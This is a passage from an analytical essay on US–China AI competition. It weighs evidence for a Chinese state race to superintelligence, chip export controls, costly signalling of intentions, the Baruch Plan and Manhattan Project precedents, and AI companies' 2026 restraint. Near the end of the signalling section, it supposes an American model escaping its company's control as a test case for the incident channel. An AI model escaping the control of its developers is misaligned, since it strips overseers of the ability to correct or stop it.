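These plans contain much less about superintelligence. *An anon asks the question*, published in April 2025 by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, notes that Beijing's early priorities were facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. The government spent only about $300 million on its much-publicised "AI megaproject" and divided the money among dozens of small research projects. An army needs good AI to operate swarms of drones, but not superintelligence.

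### The case that the race is a fiction

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, made the best-known case against the second claim. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

He set out his evidence about China in a 2025 article for The Wire China, written with the independent researcher Kristy Loke. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of heavy investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. In April 2025 China had also passed a law promising private companies more protection, which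 made an imminent state takeover of their laboratories seem unlikely.

The Chinese government was promoting the adoption of AI. Its AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it. In the party newspaper People's Daily, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

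Translation makes the official documents harder to interpret because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The party's Politburo used the term in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and some American readers took this as a sign that China had joined the race. But ChinaTalk points to a later People's Daily article that explained the term as AI that can do many tasks instead of one.

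English now has a similar problem. In September 2026, the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). An official document that uses the phrase may therefore be about ordinary chatbots.

### Who told the story in Washington

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on technology companies as power brokers, examines the American side. One of the four told much of the same history in the Transformer article. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

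Companies then used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The campaign warned on its website that the bill would give China the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal.

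This is good evidence that the story was useful to the people telling it, but it can't show that the story is false. People can profit from a justified fear, as makers of smoke alarms do. The Altman episode is more damaging than the others because Altman made a specific claim about a Chinese project, and an official who heard it did not believe him.

Companies that want America to beat China disagree about how to do it. Anthropic wants to withhold chips from China, while Nvidia has said that America "wins" by selling its technology to the world. Commercial interest also does not fully explain the export controls, since some of the Biden officials behind them came to the subject through research on catastrophic risk.

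### A debate over the same facts

A 2025 ChinaTalk article is written as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The two agree about most of the facts.

The Believer cites the Bank of China's January 2025 pledge of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, and Alibaba's announcement soon afterward of $52.4 billion over three. The Skeptic compares the annual amounts with American spending. The bank's pledge comes to $28 billion a year, spread over robots, new materials and much else, while the American Stargate project was intended to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AGI. Alibaba's comes to about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone invested $77.8 billion in 2024.

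The Believer and the Skeptic disagree most usefully about chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000 advanced chips, and nobody in China was. The Believer blames export controls and says Chinese companies would build such clusters if they could get the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across many small sites and left many underused. A single company might have struggled to buy up chips from so many owners, but the state could have pooled them and did not.

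The Skeptic also points out that the "AGI" projects funded by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology envisaged data centres with 1,024 chips, and that the ministry put AGI in the same programme as the metaverse. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for regulators to let the public use it. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a government determined to be first would not have made Baidu wait.

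ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy. It considered DeepSeek the Believer's best argument, since the company's success in early 2025 led to meetings between its chief executive and both Xi and Premier Li Qiang. The article covers China's intentions and leaves open what China could achieve. This matters for the argument about authoritarian dominance, because a government that never set out to build superintelligence could still use it if a Chinese company built it.

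### What Chinese laboratories want

The second claim looks stronger when applied to companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as the company's ultimate goal. Baidu's Robin Li was more doubtful, saying nobody yet knew how to reach AGI.

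More recent statements are similar. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* describes AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu, another leading developer, held in Beijing in January 2026, with speakers including researchers from Alibaba and Tencent. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, asked the government to ease the pressure on start-ups and treat small companies as fairly as large ones, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He sounded like a businessman seeking better conditions rather than someone running part of a national crash programme.

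Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's AI industry at the time of that year's World AI Conference, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. According to the report, this difference from American talk about AGI may lead each side to misread the other.

The definition is more ambitious than it sounds. AI research is human work, so a system that met the definition could help build its successor, which is the step that worries safety researchers most. But Chinese developers don't seem to share the belief that whoever builds such a system first will rule everyone else.

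Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies. But if American companies can race without a government project, Chinese companies can too, on smaller budgets. In a June working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The evidence against a Chinese state race is much better than the evidence against a Chinese commercial one. According to a Lowy Institute article, Chinese laboratories are doggedly pursuing American ones and are likely to follow closely if an American company reaches superintelligence.

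### What a state-run race would look like

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their articles on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. A Chinese state project to build superintelligence would probably leave signs too.

| Sign | What would count as strong evidence | What is visible in China |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing models and research | Laboratories still publish both, though the government has discouraged AI leaders from visiting the United States |
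| Centralised compute | The state moves scattered chips into a few giant sites for one project | No such project is known |
| State command | Officials set the laboratories' research goals or merge their teams | The state owns part of DeepSeek, but companies still compete and raise money separately |

The travel advice comes from a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The advice suggests that Beijing regards its AI researchers as a security concern, but a government might treat jet engine designers the same way. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still did not see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

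DeepSeek is the company to watch for evidence that China is racing. Asia Society reports that it has no conventional business model and that its valuation depends partly on an expectation of state support. The state could use its stake to direct research, or it could be propping up a national champion, as governments do with airlines. DeepSeek still intends to publish its models. If it stopped, and other companies began giving it their chips, the case that China is racing would be much stronger.

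Neither government was racing by the standard in the table, although American officials describe AI as a race more than Chinese officials do. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, says in a recording played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". China's vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, has said that his country will not engage in "unrestrained international competition". But Washington has no single state project either, and Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200.

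A secret project would be hard to detect, although a very large data centre is difficult to hide. Much of the evidence also dates from 2025 or early 2026, before AI did so much of the work of building its successors, and Chinese leaders who doubted in 2025 that AGI was near have since had reason to reconsider.

### The autumn 2026 summits

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first round had just taken place during trade talks.

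Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the Xi-Trump summit ended without a formal AI agreement. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved. The next talks had not yet taken place by mid-November. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

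Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump told other leaders there the same day that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

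Xi's words are what one would expect from a government that isn't racing, but also from one that is behind and wants the leader to slow down. The meetings are better evidence for a narrower point, that American chip controls had not made diplomacy impossible, since Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks while the controls were in force.

### What the chip controls did

The controls came out of fear of a race. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, writes in *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review that American concern shifted in 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of AI in general to the possibility that China might reach AGI first.

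China has far less compute than the United States. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, it has added about a seventh as much as the US since 2022. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

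Not all of this gap is due to the controls. American companies were also spending several times as much as Chinese ones, so China would probably have been behind even without the controls. But Chinese developers say the controls hurt. DeepSeek's chief executive has said, "Money has never been the problem for us," and blamed the bans on advanced chips instead. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted him while defending controls in a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand.

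New American curbs on AI chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes as one of the strains on the truce, may provide a better test. Chinese companies have been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, but a rule that took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If its releases slow down, that will be much more direct evidence than a comparison of national totals.

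The controls probably also helped China's chip industry. While Nvidia's best chips were freely available, a Chinese AI company had little reason to buy a Huawei chip that used more power. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025) called Huawei's Ascend 910C a homegrown alternative to American hardware. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*).

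It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. The chip fund's three rounds raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The larger increase came after the 2022 controls, but the fund was already growing before them. Lifting the controls might not reverse the trend. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip that Washington still allowed. Beijing now wants Chinese chips for its own reasons, although being cut off must be one of them.

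Chip export controls can slow China for some years and leave it less dependent on American chips afterwards. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on when powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it within two or three years, as Amodei does, will care most about China's present chip shortage. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser and expected a longer contest, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

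The controls could also provoke China in ways that compute figures don't measure. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which tighter controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Beijing has shown that it will retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need, in response to American tariffs in 2025, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But it was retaliating against tariffs rather than the controls, and restricting metal exports is different from speeding up AI research.

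### How far China's pace follows America's

There is better evidence that China reacts to American products than that it reacts to American strategy. The Politburo took up general AI only after ChatGPT became famous. Chinese successes have had a similar effect. In 2024 the investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu called believers in AGI "delusional", but the next year he said that DeepSeek was almost making him one of them.

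There is less evidence that American rhetoric changes Chinese behaviour. The Transformer article describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House had published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes what critics fear, that American hawks will weaken the case for caution in China. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

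If Chinese companies mostly follow American products, an American slowdown would slow them too, even without a treaty. Suppose they are six months behind and half of their progress comes from copying American advances. If American companies paused for a year, Chinese ones would draw level after six months. They would then have nothing left to copy, so they would continue at half speed and end the year about three months ahead. If none of their progress came from copying, they would end the year six months ahead. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's own complaint that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models implies that copying matters. Scher and colleagues' estimate that China would catch up in around six months doesn't cover how fast it would progress after that.

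The claim that China would race regardless of American conduct is therefore too strong as usually stated. China would compete regardless, and its companies would keep trying to build AGI, but it is a separate question whether the state would turn that commercial effort into a crash programme. Up to late 2026 there was little sign that it had. In the terms of Richardson's arms race model, China's own drive is large, but nobody has measured how strongly it reacts to the United States.

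The next few years may provide an answer. If Beijing pools its chips and closes its laboratories soon after a new round of American controls, the critics will have a good case that Washington helped cause it. If Beijing does so while Washington is loosening the controls and slowing its own companies, the defenders will have been right. A Chinese crash programme that followed a major advance by an American company would be the hardest case to interpret, because Beijing might be responding to the technology itself rather than to American policy.

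## Whether good intentions can be shown to a rival

How China reacts to an American lead in AI will depend partly on what Beijing thinks the lead is for. Beijing can't tell from a promise alone whether the United States means to share the benefits, because a government that meant to dominate everyone else would make the same promise to keep other countries quiet until it was too late for them to object.

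### What makes a signal believable

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments know things about themselves that their rivals need to know, and often have good reasons to lie about them. In a 1997 article he described two ways a government can still make itself believed. It can sink costs, which means spending resources it can't recover, as when it moves an army to a border. It can also tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word, as when a president makes a promise on television and voters would punish him for going back on it.

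Fearon focused mostly on threats. Andrew Kydd applied the same reasoning to reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, some states would cooperate if they trusted the other side, as in an assurance game, while others would exploit a trusting rival. A step reassures the rival only if an exploitative state would be unlikely to take it.

An expensive step is good evidence of a government's intentions only if a government with bad intentions would be much less willing to take it. Suppose that being trusted is worth 3 to any government. An honest government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres loses 1, because they may pick up some trade secrets. A government with a hidden weapons project loses 5, because it would lose the project. Only the honest one will let them in. Now suppose Washington would lose 1 by giving away vaccines, whatever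 its plans are. Both kinds of government would give them away, and the one bent on dominance may be especially keen, since it wants followers. Sharing the benefits of AI could likewise do a great deal of good and still be weak evidence of what the giver wants.

The game with a 20% risk of catastrophe shows how much a good signal could matter. Beijing does best by holding back in that game if it puts the chance of American restraint above about 29%. Suppose it starts at 20%. In the table, a sincere government is one that really will hold back:

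| What Washington does | Chance of this if sincere | Chance of this if insincere | Beijing's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it will hold back | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Takes a costly step | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Declines to take the step | 20% | 90% | 5% |

If 20 of 100 possible American governments are sincere, 16 of those would take the step, and so would eight of the 80 insincere ones. Sixteen of the 24 that take it are therefore sincere, or 67%. The test could be much weaker and Beijing's confidence in American sincerity would still end up above 29%, as long as insincere governments took the step less than half the time.

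As the last row shows, an honest government that refuses inspectors for a legitimate reason, such as fear of espionage, looks worse than if nobody had asked to inspect.

Kydd's main success story is Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet leaders had talked about peace for decades without convincing many people in Washington. In 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty that allowed inspectors onto Soviet missile sites and required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The next year he told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000. He also said he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, where a leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep them.

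A rival can learn only about the people now in charge, even from a perfect signal of good intentions. It still faces what Fearon called a commitment problem, in which a state may be unable to bind itself to behave well once it is stronger, even if its intentions today are sincere. A step that makes domination harder is therefore more valuable to a rival than one that only shows good character. Lead-then-share plans leave such steps until after the lead is secure, when it may be too late for Beijing to act on what it learns.

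### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, perhaps nine of them, and offered to give them up. The offer began as a report by a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, and a panel of advisers led by David Lilienthal, a public power official. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The advisers doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting uranium to bombs. They wanted an international authority to own the mines and run the dangerous plants, which would be spread among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it had a bomb.

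President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators that no country could veto. On 14 June he told the UN that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and tell the authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy. The United States would do this only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place. Before then, the authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, and start taking over the mines and plants.

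Washington's conduct that summer did not help show its good intentions. The navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations. Truman wrote to Baruch that month that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. On 1 August he signed a law that stopped American officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, the country's partner under the Quebec Agreement.

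Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had proposed the opposite order on 19 June. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months, and negotiators would work out the controls separately. Moscow objected to Baruch's plan because it would remove the Soviet veto and put Soviet uranium under an authority with a Western majority, while the Americans kept their bombs for an unspecified time. If the arrangement had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its arsenal and would also have learned where the Soviet mines were. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December, five days after the first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because it could not work without Soviet consent.

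Each offer required little sacrifice from the side that made it. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and the United States would give up nothing until it felt safe. An American government that wanted to keep its monopoly could have proposed Baruch's plan and counted on the Soviets to refuse, and the Soviet government proposed Gromyko's while it was building a bomb.

Historians still disagree about how sincere the Americans were. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), are harsher about Washington and doubt that it expected Moscow to accept the deal it offered. Acheson and Lilienthal do seem to have wanted a deal, and both disliked Baruch's changes. There is less doubt about Stalin. As Holloway argues, he would probably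 have wanted his own bomb whatever Truman offered, so a bolder American offer would probably have failed too, though Stalin's refusal would then have revealed more about him. People who can read both governments' papers have argued about the plan for decades, so Stalin could hardly have judged American sincerity from Baruch's speech.

### Beijing's answers in September 2026

Amodei made China a similar offer in his September essay on pacing AI, although he had no power to make it for his country. He wrote that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation. He also proposed restrictions on chips and models that, if they worked well, would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

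China's foreign ministry replied two days later. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that when a journalist asked him the next day how China judged the risks, he called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, published the day before. He also said that no country or company could find the solutions alone, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI.

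The charge of "technological hegemony" from China's commerce ministry was probably about another dispute. Stan reported it as a response to the essay, but the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, when responding to a warning from American security agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models. In that statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, the ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use on Chinese models. It accused Washington of wanting a monopoly on computing power, offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The phrase "Cold War script" comes from Stan's headline, and neither ministry used it.

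The Global Times, a state newspaper, developed the argument about mixed signals. In its article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang says Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Two days later the paper quoted another commentator, Ma Jihua, who doubted that any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Qi (2026) argues in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that American officials who reject a slowdown and executives who ask for one share the aim of containing China.

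These reports show what the Chinese government wants people to hear, but they are poor evidence of what its leaders privately believe, since a state newspaper would be very unlikely to quote an expert who found Amodei persuasive. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) comes a little closer to private views. Its unnamed sources said that Chinese officials were increasingly anxious that someone could use Anthropic's Mythos model as a weapon against China, and questioned why the company would not let China use it for ordinary purposes.

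Xiang's point still deserves an answer, although asking for cooperation and restrictions at once is not strictly a contradiction. Washington and Moscow negotiated over missiles while building them. Beijing has good reason to believe the plan to widen the lead, because an executive who wanted to lull China is unlikely to have announced it. It has no such reason to believe the request for cooperation, which a sincere American and a cynical one would both make. A leader who wanted to freeze the race while ahead, as Ma suspects, would also ask everyone to slow down.

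Amodei also does not speak for Washington, so a Chinese official who believed all of his essay would still have had to plan for Trump's policy. The day after the essay appeared, Trump played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The angry replies were also easy to make and bound no one. By the end of the month, Beijing had agreed to the AI dialogue and incident channel, and the Associated Press reported that the two governments would also sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

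### Signals that Washington could send

Accepting inspections is the most promising signal, because a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse them. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposes a way to check. Each advanced chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each record came from. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of that run to check the developer's account.

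A small sample can catch large violations. If a developer used 10% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 30 chips would miss it only about 4% of the time. If it used 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips to do nearly as well. Sampling would not catch a run on chips in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

Such checks reveal conduct rather than intentions, but that may be enough. If Beijing could see that no American company was training a model beyond an agreed limit, it would have less need to guess at Washington's motives. Washington could expel the inspectors, but the expulsion would be a warning, like the seizure of a uranium plant under the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought about a year's warning would be enough. If AI systems can quickly build better ones, a rival might have much less time to respond.

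Outside evaluators inside AI companies would tell Beijing less about American intentions. They can establish whether a company tests its models and acts on the results, but companies could do both under a careful government that wanted to dominate the world. Beijing has at least hinted that it would value such evaluators. According to Bloomberg, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote in August that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Whether this was a sincere request or an opening bid, Washington could partly meet it with little risk to its security. Beijing would learn most if the evaluators' findings reached Chinese experts, but American security agencies would like that least.

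Easing the chip controls has so far done little to show good intentions, although giving away part of the lead ought to be a strong signal. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025, six weeks after agreeing a trade truce with Xi. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw no sign that he had received anything in return, and noted that Beijing had already signalled that Chinese buyers would have to keep using Huawei's products. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted Washington's selective approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and limiting China's computing power, rather than a softening towards China. Kydd's theory would predict this response. Nvidia's profits are enough to explain the sales, so Beijing can learn little from them about whether Washington wants to dominate.

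AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes that Washington tie the quality of the chips it exports to the performance of China's own, keeping a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. This rule might be easier for China to interpret. It could show that Washington wasn't trying to widen the gap, though China would still have to accept staying behind.

Sharing safety research is easier to start but reveals less about a government's intentions. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments share AI research and agree on how to define urgent safety concerns. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* proposes starting with information about risks and ways to assess them, without expecting an agreement yet. A government seeking dominance might do both, since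 it too would want its rival's AI to stay under control. These exchanges could prevent accidents even if they prove nothing about motives. Sharing a valuable alignment method that also made AI more useful as a weapon would be a better signal, because a government seeking dominance would be very reluctant to share it.

### A deal backed by a threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and co-author Simon Goldstein base their case on China's interests rather than its trust. They argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", using trade restrictions as leverage to win a deal that binds both countries.

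A threat of this kind could persuade China even if Beijing cares little about American intentions, but it needs to come with a promise. As Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a threat works only if the other side believes that giving in will spare it the punishment. If Beijing expects the chip controls to continue whatever it does, it has no reason to slow down to get them eased. Amodei's plan has this weakness because it would keep the controls in place throughout. A mutual deal would work better because Beijing could see American companies slow down and the pressure ease.

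The threat to tighten restrictions could also provoke the reaction it is meant to prevent. If Beijing thinks Washington wants to hold China back, it will see the threat as further evidence, and it can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. The proposal is most likely to work if the offer is specific enough for Beijing to test, for example by stating which restrictions would end once inspectors confirmed compliance with each limit.

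### The same doubt about China

Defenders of a lead can apply every part of this argument to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports talks but says China has little willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments. Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party does not seek coexistence. Beijing's statements about keeping AI under control are no better evidence of its intentions than Washington's are, and a safety framework it wrote for itself gives outsiders no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then built more of them.

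China could signal its intentions better than it has, for example by inviting foreign inspectors into its largest data centres or letting outside evaluators test its best models before release. Chinese companies' open-weight models let anyone examine the finished product, but the companies also release them to win users, so the releases are weak evidence of the state's aims. If fear of Chinese dominance is used to justify an American lead, both countries should be held to the same standard, and neither has done much to reassure the other.

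A refusal from Beijing would still be hard to interpret. China has fewer chips, and inspectors might show an enemy where to strike. Chinese leaders also remember what happened to Gorbachev. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls mentioning Soviet-American nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark can't establish what China's leaders think, but it suggests why a government might avoid the gestures that most reassure rivals, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone.

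Kydd's work suggests starting with steps so small that either side could survive being cheated, and taking larger ones only if both keep their word. The incident channel could be used this way. Suppose an American model escaped from a company's control and Washington told Beijing promptly, before journalists found out. The admission would be embarrassing, and a government that wanted to hide how far its AI had advanced would be tempted to stay silent, so the disclosure would give Beijing some evidence of good faith. Beijing could do the same the next time a Chinese system failed.

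## Whether leaders spend a lead on caution

Even if Beijing believed American promises, Washington would still have to keep them. Lead-then-share strategists expect the leading country to use part of its lead to make AI safer, and Aschenbrenner gives the example of a six-month pause. No country has yet done this with AI. The nearest precedent is the wartime atomic bomb project, whose leaders learned in late 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb.

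### The Manhattan Project after the German threat faded

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. In late November 1944, the American intelligence team Alsos followed Allied troops into Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. General Groves wanted more proof, and he got it in April 1945, when the team found a small reactor in a cave at Haigerloch that had never sustained a chain reaction.

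Work on the atomic bomb did not slow down after Germany surrendered. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, testified in 1954 that its scientists never worked harder to speed it up than between the surrender and the bombing of Japan.

By then the project had other purposes. The committee overseeing it had discussed the Japanese fleet as a first target in May 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Groves also had the Soviet Union in mind. He testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge of the project.

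Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to leave once he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. People usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and a few had doubts but feared for their careers. Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure put no pressure on anyone else.

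This is only one case, and in some ways a poor match for AI. Nobody had promised to spend a lead over Germany on safety, and the war with Japan gave the project a reason to hurry that a peacetime leader would not have. But it shows that people can keep racing after their original reason for it is gone.

The Manhattan Project's safety record is closer to the question about AI. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others did calculations to check, even though many of them thought Germany might be ahead. In May 1946, when no other country had a bomb, Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over a plutonium core at Los Alamos, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. A colleague, Harry Daghlian, had died after a similar accident the year before, but the laboratory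 stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's death. The physicists were careful about dangers that frightened them, and whether they were ahead seems to have made little difference.

### What AI companies did in 2026

The best example of a company using a lead for caution is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards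 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic probably found it easier to wait two months because it was ahead. But it delayed sales rather than research. A company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one, so the restriction may have cost Anthropic revenue without reducing its lead.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They could not commit their employers to anything, but unlike Rotblat, they could state their worries publicly. Amodei borrowed their phrase for the title of his September essay.

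Anthropic could take only the first of that essay's three steps on its own. It promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have inside banks. The evaluators would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

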